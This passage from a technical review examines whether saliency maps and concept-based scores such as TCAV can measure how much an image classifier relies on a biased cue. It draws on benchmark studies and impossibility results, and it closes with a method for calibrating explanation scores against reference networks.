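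Bacha and George then raised, in steps, the share of training pictures that contained the square. The network's accuracy on sheep fell, and the importance of the square's pixels in the training pictures rose. This is one of the few experiments in which saliency values increased along with reliance. The values cannot yet be used to measure reliance, because nobody has worked out which value corresponds to which loss of accuracy. The method also requires access to the training data. Users who have only the finished network can at least look separately at pictures that lack the suspected cue. If the network often fails on these pictures while its maps look reasonable, it may be relying on something the pictures lack.

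### Pixels without class information can receive attribution

A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but helps a model interpret another feature. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of background areas that reveal the lighting in a photograph. The lighting may be unrelated to the class, but a network can use it to correct the brightness of the object.

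Suppose an object's own brightness is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and the light adds $d$ to the whole picture. The object then has the value $\pm 1 + d$ and the background has the value $d$. Subtracting the background value from the object value always gives the correct class, so a good model has a weight of 1 on the object and −1 on the background. With $d = 3$ and an object of the brighter class, the values are 4 and 3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 4 to the object and −3 to the background, so 43% of the absolute attribution is on the background. With $d = 0.5$, the share is only 25%, although the model and its accuracy are the same.

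This attribution is right about the pixels, because editing only the background changes the model's output. But a change in lighting shifts the background and object values equally and leaves the output unchanged, so the model does not rely on lighting and is equally accurate on bright and dark pictures. A user who took the highlighted background for a sign of bias would be wrong. Clark and colleagues count such attribution as an error because they regard a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class.

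To measure how often this happens, Clark and colleagues created 64 by 64 pixel images that contain a T-shaped or L-shaped figure made of four squares. The figure's pixels are the ones that should receive attribution. Some backgrounds were independent noise and others were smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. With smoothed noise, a pixel next to the figure reveals the noise that also affects the figure, so a network can use that pixel as a suppressor. They trained linear, fully connected and convolutional networks and tested 16 explanation methods.

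In most cases, the maps matched the figures less well when the background was smoothed noise. The study also compared the methods with simple filters that do not use the network. When the figures varied in position and rotation and the background was smoothed noise, an edge-detecting filter did better than nearly all the explanation methods. Such a filter would produce the same map for every network, so its map cannot contain information about reliance. The result shows that a map can agree well with the known important region for reasons unrelated to the network, though it does not prove that the explanation methods' maps contain no information about reliance.

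Clark and colleagues point out that the test treats all the pixels of a figure as important, while a network might recognise the figure from its outline or one of its corners. Their scores penalise attribution outside the figure more than gaps within it, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. A user who sees a bright region can check whether it is associated with the label in the training data. If it is not, it may be a suppressor.

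### The network's design and the method affect the values

Clark and colleagues also found that different types of networks produced very different maps for the same pictures, even though all the networks classified well. The maps differed in which parts of the figure they highlighted and in where they wrongly highlighted the background. Some of these differences may reflect what the networks used, but others come from how a saliency method interacts with the network's design.

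Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) studied these interactions in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, using 23 explanation methods and networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each picture into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time and recorded how much the score of the correct class fell. They then rank-correlated these drops with the total attribution in each patch. A deleted patch is an unusual input and might lower the score for that reason alone, so they first trained each network further on pictures, half of which had a patch missing.

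For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the best method that works with any network reached a correlation of only 0.25. The correlation was lower in deeper and wider networks. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using averages from the training data, improved the correlation for every method tested. Also removing the bias terms improved it further for almost all methods. These changes reduced the network's accuracy from 76.9% to 73.3%. Calculating the attributions from probabilities instead of scores made almost every method worse.

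A bias term is a constant that a network adds whatever the picture shows, so no pixel accounts for it. Suppose the pixels of a picture contribute 2 to a score and the bias term adds 3. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives attributions that add up to 2, not 5. In a network without a bias term that reaches the same score, they would add up to 5. The difference between the two networks' values would therefore reflect their design, and not necessarily how much they rely on a cue. Hesse and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation does harm partly because it contains bias terms, though normalising itself may also have an effect.

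Their measure is based on how the patches rank within a picture. If every score drop were twice as large in one network as in another, the same map could correlate perfectly with the drops in both. So even a method that did very well on this test might not be able to show how much more one network relies on a ball than the other does.

Some methods have more difficulty representing evidence against a class than evidence for it. In the hand-built network, Brandt and colleagues measured whether pixels with positive values in a map contributed positively, and whether those with negative values contributed negatively. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.70 out of 1 for positive contributions and 0.44 for negative ones. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, scored 0.70 and 0.47. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) extends the approach to vision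 transformers, a newer type of network, and also reports an imbalance between positive and negative contributions.

Some methods do not have this weakness. Integrated Gradients scored 0.94 and 1.00, and multiplying each pixel by its gradient scored 0.86 and 1.00. Several others also reached 1.00 for negative contributions, but Grad-CAM did so only because its maps contain no negative values that could be wrong. The weakness matters for bias because a cue often works against a class. If a beard lowers the nurse score, the Grad-CAM map for nurse does not show it, but the map for doctor might. Comparing networks of different designs that have the same flip rate can show whether differences in values come from the design. If their attribution masses differ, the same mass does not mean the same reliance in every design.

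### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit for methods with two properties. One is completeness, in a general form that replaces the output for a single baseline picture with the average output over a set of baseline pictures $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

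Here $\phi_j$ is the value of feature $j$. The other property, linearity, requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the value it would have if its function were the entire model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations in which other features keep their values or take baseline values.

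The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves when feature $j$ changes by at most $\delta$ from its present value $x_j$. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take all values from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$ and some beyond, and the baseline includes values outside this interval. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is not almost black.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour one prescribes inside the interval, the set must include the models that follow it there and continue outside in two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

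Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two possible behaviours inside the interval, for example a constant output and an output that rises with the feature. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to decide between them. The specificity of the rule is the probability of correctly choosing $g_0$, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing $g_1$, each for the model on which the rule does worst. For every pair of behaviours and every rule,

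$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it does as well as the best possible rule. A rule that always detects $g_1$ must have a specificity of zero.

For any behaviour inside the interval and any attribution value, the proof constructs a model that has both. In a one-pixel example, the brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.1, so the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. One model outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 throughout the interval. Another also outputs 0 at the baseline, but its output rises from 0 to 2 across the interval and passes through 1 at 0.5. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(0.5) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. Yet changing the brightness by 0.1 has no effect on the first model's output and changes the second's by 1. A third model that outputs 1 everywhere behaves exactly like the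 first inside the interval, but its attribution is 0. The attribution can vary in this way because it depends on the output at the baseline, which is outside the interval and can take any value regardless of the model's behaviour inside it.

The result also holds for groups of features, so summing the values over all of a ball's pixels does not get around it. It applies to detecting cues too, because a user cannot reliably tell a model that ignores a watermark from one that responds to it.

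The theorem covers the worst case among all models in the set, so training might still produce only models for which attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. On the three image datasets, plain gradients and the other local methods were also close to guessing. However, each feature in these datasets was a single pixel, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger regions such as a ball, where the effects may be much stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for a simple family of curves, where the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response in 25 to 50% of cases.

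Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them and cannot show whether they are reliable. For small enough changes to a feature, the gradient correctly shows whether the output responds, but removing a ball is not a small change. The theorem also does not rule out a correlation between attribution and reliance among networks with the same design and similar training. Such a correlation would be extra knowledge about those networks, which the theorem implies is necessary to do better than chance.

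One can also run the model on changed pictures. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries random values of a feature and reports a dependence if the output changes by more than a set amount. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does. Their formula then gives a sensitivity of 92% after five trials, with no false alarms, for detecting an output change of 0.01 when one pixel varies by up to 0.05. For ten pixels that vary independently, the test needs about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Someone who already suspects that the model relies on the ball can avoid this search by changing all of the ball's pixels together.

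More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time, because equally good models may differ in which of them they rely on most. If every cat with a ball also wore a collar, one network might learn to rely mainly on the ball and another mainly on the collar. A faithful ranking would then put the ball first for one network and the collar first for the other, so it would not be stable.

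### Maps that correctly answer another question

A saliency method can be accurate without measuring reliance. In the model that needs either a cat or a marker, Integrated Gradients gives the marker 0.5, which is a reasonable share of the credit for an output that rose from 0 to 1 when both appeared. Occlusion gives it 0, which is also correct, because this picture did not need the marker. Neither value shows what the model would do with pictures that have no clear cat.

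Some methods do well when tested against a known right answer. In the hand-built network, Integrated Gradients had the best overall score, 0.94 out of 1 when the score accounted for the sign of each contribution. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient scored 0.90, and Grad-CAM scored 0.46. Brandt and colleagues note that a black baseline suits classes that require a pattern to be present, which probably helped Integrated Gradients. They also divided each map by its largest absolute value before scoring it. The scores therefore measure only whether values were right relative to each other within a picture, so a method could do well even if its values did not grow with reliance.

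Benchmarks rank the methods differently. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 by deleting the pixels each method rated highest, and found that the ranking depended strongly on what replaced the deleted pixels. Hesse and colleagues got almost the same ranking with black, random and blurred patches, possibly because their networks had learned to handle missing patches. On their test, Integrated Gradients performed well with uniform instead of black baselines, and Grad-CAM was among the better methods.

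Changing the method can help with particular faults. Salek and Enguehard replaced the straight path of Integrated Gradients with one that avoids regions where the output changes steeply. In their experiments, this method marked the black jets and gave similar values to points with similar outputs. It also requires the absolute values to add up to the change in output, which prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. But if the signed values add up to the same change, none of them can have the opposite sign to it, so the method cannot show a cue that counts against the predicted class.

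Changing the network helps more. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.797 for BagNet-33, which scores small patches of a picture separately and averages the results. Because each patch adds to the score separately, the map shows its actual contribution. BagNet-33 was less accurate than ResNet-50, however, at 68.4% compared with 76.9%. A patch containing a face also still combines gender with age and expression, so the map would not separate these cues.

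Integrated Gradients can measure reliance exactly if the baseline is the same photograph with the ball removed, instead of a black picture. Pixels outside the ball's area then equal the baseline and receive a value of zero. By completeness, the values inside the area add up to the output with the ball minus the output without it, which is the network's reliance on the ball in that photograph. But anyone who has both photographs can run the network on each and subtract the outputs, without calculating a map.

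## Estimating the degree from concept scores

A saliency map marks a region, so it cannot separate a person's gender from their age or glasses. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) avoids this problem because the user defines the concept with example pictures. It gives each concept and class a number between 0 and 100%, which measures how consistently a small step towards the concept raises the class score. This number does not measure the degree of bias, and it can reach 100% for a network that barely relies on the concept. In Tong and Kagal's gender test, the metric based on TCAV scores (M4) differed little between a network with a small accuracy gap and one with a large gap.

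### The choices behind a score

To compute a TCAV score for balls in the class cat, a user has to choose pictures of balls, contrast pictures, a layer, a number of runs and a significance threshold. A few dozen concept pictures can be enough to find a link between a concept and a class. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class dumbbell than the other concepts they tried.

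The contrast pictures are usually random photographs, but they can show a related concept, as in Tong and Kagal's vectors for men and women. Kim and colleagues suggest this for concepts that overlap, such as brown hair and black hair. The vector then represents the difference between the two hair colours.

The choice of layer affects both the vector and the score. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could detect colours throughout a network, but detected objects and people better in later layers. The concept "striped" influenced the score for the class zebra in earlier layers, while the influence of a race concept on the class ping-pong ball grew in layers closer to the output. They regard the layers near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction.

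The number of runs and the significance threshold are for the t-test that TCAV uses to guard against meaningless vectors. The test checks whether the average score over all runs differs from 50%. In one layer, it removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in the class zebra.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV with a cue whose usefulness they could control. They printed a word at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, the word always named the object. In the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of random captions.

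To find out what each network had learned, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions, which would be low if the network depended on the words rather than recognising the objects. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts, image and caption. They defined the image concept with the photographs of each class, and the caption concept with pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

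For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption and had high TCAV scores for the image concept. The networks differed more on cucumbers. Networks trained with less reliable captions recognised cucumbers better without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the image concept.

Only the cucumbers show a gradual change, and with four networks, a score unrelated to accuracy would put them in the right order one time in 24. Kim and colleagues plotted the scores beside the accuracies but did not calculate a correlation or how many points of TCAV score correspond to a given loss of accuracy. Accuracy without captions also does not show how a network responds to a wrong caption. A network might recognise a cucumber without a caption but still call it a cab when the caption is "cab". TCAV also did well in Yang and Kim's test with dogs in scenes, but that test had hardly any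 intermediate cases.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from saliency maps which cue mattered more. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either entirely correct or entirely random captions. In each of six tasks, participants looked at four pictures with maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales and their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

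The maps led people to the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either did not differ significantly or favoured the wrong cue. People reported high confidence about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led people to the right cue, the other type did not.

This is evidence against using these saliency maps to compare two cues. It does not show that people would do better with TCAV scores, because Kim and colleagues did not show anyone those scores. The participants also only had to decide which cue mattered more, which is easier than estimating how much more it mattered.

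Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on five levels. For level 1, a mild form, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, so the score helped explain a real fault, but it did not show how many of these mistakes the aneurysms caused.

### Counting signs

TCAV uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity, not its size. Suppose that in one network, 95 of 100 cat pictures have a sensitivity of +0.001 to the ball concept and the other five have −0.001. The TCAV score is 95%, and the average sensitivity is 0.0009. In a second network, 60 pictures have a sensitivity of +5 and 40 have −0.1. The score is lower, at 60%, but the average sensitivity is 2.96, more than 3,000 times as large.

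The problem also affects the simple classifier that recognises a cat when $a + bm > 0$. If the ball's concept vector points exactly along $m$, a small step along it raises the score for every picture whenever $b$ is positive. The TCAV score is therefore 100% for $b = 0.25$, 0.5 and 1, although the flip rates are 25%, 50% and 75%.

In most networks, something similar happens in the last layer before the output, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Every picture has the same gradient there, so a single concept vector gives a score of either 0 or 100%. The average over several runs can fall between these values only because the vector changes from run to run.

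The significance test does not show how large the bias is, because the p-value depends heavily on how many times the user repeats the fitting. Suppose the scores from different runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. An average of 52% over 500 runs would be highly significant, while an average of 56% over the 10 runs that Tong and Kagal used would not.

The test may not even be reliable for detecting a link. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) applied it to colours with the class apron and textures with the class great white shark, pairs that seemed unrelated. The t-test found a significant link in every case. They proposed a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, fits new vectors and compares the real score with the scores from these meaningless vectors. This test found links in 5% of the colour cases and 13%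 of the texture cases, and in none after a correction for multiple testing. According to Pfau and colleagues, the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. But they chose the pairs by intuition, and the network may use colour to recognise aprons, so some of the apparent false alarms could be real links.

Averaging the sensitivities instead of counting their signs would distinguish the two networks with scores of 95% and 60%, but the average would need a scale. If adding a ball moves the activations by 10 units along the concept vector in one network and by 1 unit in another, a sensitivity of 0.2 corresponds to a change in class score of about 2 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Tokas and colleagues argue in *Hide and Seek* that the size of a change in a concept is hard to define at all. If the user picks different example pictures, the vector and the sensitivity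 change even though the network does not.

### Variation between runs

The same network and concept pictures may give a score of 70% in one run and 50% in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied whether using more random contrast pictures would prevent this. They proved that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of contrast pictures, so ten times as many pictures reduce the variance to a tenth. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models confirmed this, and the sensitivity of each image became more stable at the same rate.

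In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, though, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling at some point, however many contrast pictures they added. They attribute this mainly to borderline images, whose true sensitivity is zero or close to it. Suppose that of 100 cat pictures, 40 have a clearly positive sensitivity, 20 have a clearly negative one, and 40 have a true sensitivity of zero. Adding contrast pictures reduces the random error in the vector, but even a tiny error gives the borderline pictures a positive or negative sign. If those 40 pictures respond alike, they all switch sign together, and the score jumps between 40% and 80%.

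This is a particular problem for unbiased networks. If a network ignores the ball completely, every picture has a true sensitivity of zero, so a single run could give any score from 0 to 100%. Someone who runs TCAV once on such a network might conclude that the ball is the network's main cue.

Averaging the scores over several runs makes them more stable, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting a fixed set of contrast pictures among many runs of modest size. They studied only the stability of the scores, so a stable average could still be a poor estimate of how much the model relies on the concept.

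Dividing the pictures also changes the score that one should expect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the estimated sensitivity of an image as normally distributed around its true value $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ example pictures per run. The expected share of runs with a positive sign is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table shows the result for $\mu = 0.1\,\sigma$ and a total of 400 example pictures.

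| Runs | Pictures per run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 98% |
| 4 | 100 | 84% |
| 16 | 25 | 69% |

The network's sensitivity is the same in every row, but the expected score falls as the runs get smaller. Two studies that divide their pictures differently can therefore get different scores for equally biased networks.

### A smoother count

Schnoor and colleagues replace the abrupt change from 0 to 1 at a sensitivity of zero with a smooth curve. For $m$ images of a class, their score is

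$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity of image $i$, $\tau_i$ is its standard error (how much it would typically vary with new example pictures), and $\kappa$ sets the steepness of the curve. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior preference for any value.

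An image with a sensitivity of 0.001 and a standard error of 0.002 now contributes 0.69 instead of 1. Small changes in the vector shift a borderline image's contribution slightly instead of flipping it between 0 and 1. Another setting, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected score as averaging $s$ separate runs, with no larger variance under the model, and needs only one vector, fitted to all the pictures at once. Schnoor and colleagues therefore recommend a single run for this score. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs, but for the ordinary count, where the abrupt change between 0 and 1 makes a single run unstable.

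The smoother count is more stable, but it measures confidence in the sign of an effect, not how large the effect is. If the user collects enough pictures to reduce the standard error from 0.002 to 0.0002, the image with a sensitivity of 0.001 contributes almost exactly 1, as does an image with a sensitivity of 5 and a standard error of 1.

The two networks with ordinary scores of 95% and 60% would also keep their misleading order. If the standard error is 0.0002 throughout the first network, its smooth score with $\kappa = 1$ is still 95%. If the second network's 60 large sensitivities are clearly positive and its 40 sensitivities of −0.1 have a standard error of 0.2, each of those 40 contributes 0.31, and the score rises from 60% to only 72%.

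Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and between 40 and 400 example pictures. The method reduced the variance but hardly changed the concept rankings. If ordinary TCAV scores rank two cues wrongly because they ignore size, this kind of smoothing is unlikely to correct the ranking.

### Vectors that represent more than the concept

One common way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the average activations of the contrast pictures from those of the concept pictures. The contrast pictures then affect the vector as much as the concept pictures do, but *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of contrast pictures is rather arbitrary.

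Suppose a layer has two activations, one for balls and one for grass. The concept pictures show balls on lawns, and their average activations are (1, 1). If the contrast pictures are indoor photographs without balls, their average is (0, 0), and subtracting it gives the vector (1, 1), which represents both balls and grass. If the contrast pictures show empty lawns, their average is (0, 1) and the vector is (1, 0), which represents only balls. For a network whose cat score depends on grass but not balls, the "ball" concept gets a TCAV score of 100% with the indoor photographs and 0% with the lawns.

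In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a concept vector entangled if it also points towards another concept. They found that entanglement made the TCAV results of a skin cancer classifier impossible to interpret, and that the choice of contrast pictures could substantially change what a vector meant. Tong and Kagal's gender vectors were entangled too, since they also measured race.

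In the bird experiments, too, an attribute can be more common in some species than in others, so a vector computed from all birds with and without it may partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues also computed a vector from comparisons within each species. The two vectors could give considerably different scores, and the smooth count could not remove the difference. Comparing birds of the same species, or lawns with and without balls, is a better remedy, but it requires labels for the other feature.

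One can also make the vectors of different concepts perpendicular, so that they overlap less. Tokas and colleagues did this with vectors that image-text models produced from written descriptions. On face images, it raised the correlation between their own attribution scores and the measured effects from 0.53 to 0.62 with one model, but lowered it from 0.37 to 0.24 with another.

A concept score can also depend on the layer tested and on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues show that vectors for the same concept in two layers generally affect the output differently. They recommend testing several layers, but this gives several scores for one cue, and networks of different designs have no obvious matching layers. They also found that a vector can represent a concept at a particular place, such as stripes on the right of the image. If the concept pictures always show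 the ball on the left, the score may not apply to balls elsewhere. Such vectors can help test whether a network responds to a cue only in one place.

Scores can also be manipulated. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues took a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of objects and adjusted the concept vector to push the TCAV scores of three classes towards 0 or 100%, as they chose. They describe this as a worst case, and they worked directly with the activations, so the result does not show how much ordinary choices of pictures would distort a score. But a developer who wanted a biased network to look harmless would have a reason to choose the vector this way, so an auditor would need to see the example pictures and repeat the calculation with others.

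### A small step compared with a real change

Even a vector that represents only the intended cue does not show what happens when the cue changes by a realistic amount. Pfau and colleagues tested this on microscope images of lymph nodes. They increased the contrast of all the cancerous tissue in the training images to make contrast a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is almost invisible, and measured how much the network's prediction changed.

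Pfau and colleagues compared these changes with TCAV's sensitivities for the individual images. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, was −0.09. They also moved the activations a fixed distance along the concept vector and ran the rest of the network on the result. The correlation between the resulting change in output and the measured effect was 0.85.

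A second test used pictures of clothes in which T-shirts had a spiral texture and other shirts had a zigzag texture. The fixed step ordered 64% of image pairs correctly and TCAV ordered 53% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The fixed step's advantage was much smaller for textures than for contrast.

Unlike a derivative at a single point, the fixed step accounts for possible non-linear responses in the later layers. It also came close to meeting one requirement for measuring a degree of bias, since the measured effect was usually near zero when the estimate for an image was near zero. However, these results compare images within a single network. The step has the same length in every network, although a 3% change in contrast may move the activations further in one network than in another.

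Pfau and colleagues describe a whole class by the share of its images for which the step does not lower the output, which again discards the size of the effect. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe classes rather than single images, so its failure to rank individual images does not prove that its class scores are equally poor.

### Concept scores compared with masking

Tokas and colleagues compared the class-level scores of concepts with their measured effects. They trained three networks, a ResNet-18, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ConvNeXt, on two image collections. For CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, they used two classes, "attractive" and "male", and 26 concepts, such as eyeglasses. For COCO-Stuff, which contains everyday scenes, they used 20 classes and 103 concepts.

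Tokas and colleagues measured the effect of a concept by blacking out its region in 100 images and recording the average drop in the class probability. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between these drops and the attribution scores from each explanation method. The methods included TCAV and the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), a simpler model that imitates the network. A PCBM first scores how strongly each concept appears in an image, then predicts the network's output as a weighted sum of those scores. The weights serve as the attribution scores. They tried three versions of the PCBM with different image encoders. Their own method, Hide and Seek, finds the concept's region automatically, hides it and measures the drop in output.

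| Images and network | TCAV | Hide and Seek | PCBM (ResNet-18) | PCBM (SigLIP) | PCBM (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.319 | 0.615 | 0.180 | 0.208 | 0.149 |
| CelebA, ViT | 0.213 | 0.507 | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.142 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.192 | 0.421 | 0.258 | 0.291 | 0.201 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.030 | 0.315 | 0.058 | 0.163 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff, ViT | 0.085 | 0.342 | 0.018 | 0.211 | 0.199 |
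| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.117 | 0.257 | 0.059 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

TCAV's correlations range from 0.19 to 0.32 for faces and from 0.03 to 0.12 for scenes. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.32 means TCAV puts about 61% of concept pairs in the right order, and 0.03 means about 51%. Hide and Seek's highest correlation, 0.615, corresponds to about 72%.

The value of 0.319 is also the average of two very different TCAV correlations for the face classes, 0.478 for "attractive" and 0.160 for "male". With 26 concepts, a correlation below about 0.39 could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that TCAV ranked the concepts for "male" better than chance.

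As Tokas and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours Hide and Seek because both the method and the reference hide a region and measure the drop in probability. When they took the images for their method from two other face collections, the correlations for ResNet-18 were still 0.571 and 0.463. The advantage therefore does not depend on using the same photographs, although these tests still compared one form of masking with another.

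The reference also has faults. Blacking out the region for blond hair removes the hair as well as its colour, and a black patch may change the output simply because it looks unnatural. TCAV might therefore agree better with a reference that changed only the hair colour.

Poor concept pictures may have contributed to TCAV's low correlations on COCO-Stuff. The pictures came from a cropped version of Broden, a widely used collection of concept examples. Tokas and colleagues inspected it and dropped 27 of its 170 concepts, including clock, mouth and eye, because their pictures were wrongly labelled. Any errors in the remaining concepts would distort the TCAV vectors but would not affect Hide and Seek, which finds its images using the concept's name.

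Most importantly for estimating a degree of bias, these correlations only compare concepts within one network. They measure how well a method can identify whether eyeglasses matter more than a smile, but not whether it can identify which of two networks relies more on eyeglasses. Tokas and colleagues advise users of their method to compare the ranks of concepts rather than interpret individual values.

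### A planted block at eleven strengths

Tokas and colleagues also compared networks with different degrees of bias, partly to answer the objection that their reference resembles their method. They added a coloured block to the training images, in a fixed place and with a different colour for each class. For each image collection, they trained 11 networks, with the block in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the images. As the share increased, the networks did worse on images without the block than on images with it.

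They scored the real concepts, such as eyeglasses, rather than the block itself, and averaged the absolute values of the scores for each network. A network that relies more on the block should rely less on real concepts, so its average should be lower. They then correlated these averages with the networks' accuracy.

The paper describes this correlation in two ways. The text uses the accuracy on images without blocks at four shortcut rates, while the table's caption uses the accuracy gap at all 11 rates. The published p-values fit 11 rates. For example, the published p-value for a correlation of 0.27 is 0.42, which is correct for 11 networks, but with four it would be 0.73. The caption is therefore right about the number of networks. It is probably also right about the accuracy gap, though the p-values cannot confirm this. Both accuracy measures should fall as the bias grows, so a good method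 should have a positive correlation with either.

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Only Hide and Seek has a strong positive correlation on both collections. TCAV's two correlations have opposite signs, and neither differs significantly from zero. The correlations of two PCBM versions also change sign between the collections. The third version has a strong negative correlation on faces because its weights suddenly became very large for the most biased network, which could no longer classify images without the block. An unusually large weight can therefore mean that the simpler model has failed to imitate the network.

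TCAV may have had a further disadvantage here, because its neutral value is 50%, not zero. The average score is 50% if half the concepts score 100% and the other half score 0%, but also if the network ignores all of them and each scores 50%. The average can therefore stay the same when the network stops relying on the concepts, unless one first subtracts 50% from every score. Tokas and colleagues do not mention this step.

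The test is also indirect for every method. A network's average reliance on real concepts could fall because it has learned to use the block or has learned less about the images in general. Someone auditing a network for a suspected cue would want a score for that cue. Tokas and colleagues could have fitted a concept vector to pictures of the block and checked whether its TCAV score rose with the shortcut rate. But TCAV counts signs, so the score might have reached 100% at a low shortcut rate and stayed there while the networks became more biased.

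## Calibrating explanations against reference models

Even an unbiased model rarely has an explanation score of zero. In the ship experiment, a network that ignored the hull's colour would still put about 30% of its Grad-CAM attribution on the hull. A user with a score from only one network can't tell how much of it comes from bias. Reference models, which have a known degree of bias, can provide a scale for interpreting the score.

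### Reading a degree off a curve

The user first trains a series of reference networks with different degrees of bias, using the same design as the audited network and several random starts at each level. They measure each network's actual degree of bias, such as its flip rate, because the training mix only sets the intended one. They then calculate the explanation score of every reference network with the same images, method and settings, and draw a curve $g$ through the average scores. Finally, they calculate the audited network's score $s$ and find the degree $d$ at which the curve has that height:

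$$\hat{d} = g^{-1}(s)$$

The scores in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Flip rate of the reference networks | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average explanation score | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

An audited network with a score of 0.38 lies two fifths of the way from 0.36 to 0.41, so its estimated flip rate is 14%.

Networks with the same flip rate won't all have the same score. If their scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, the error in the estimate is roughly

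$$\sigma_d \approx \frac{\sigma_s}{|g'(d)|}$$

where $g'$ is the slope of the curve. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimate of 14% has an error of about 4 points. Between 30% and 40% the curve is five times flatter, so the error there is about 20 points. This curve could enforce a limit of 10 or 15%, but it could not tell a flip rate of 30% from one of 40%.

### Curves that cannot be inverted

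If the curve is flat everywhere, as it nearly is for Tong and Kagal's metric M2, a score is compatible with almost any degree of bias. With more reference networks, we could estimate the curve's height more precisely, but this would not make it steeper.

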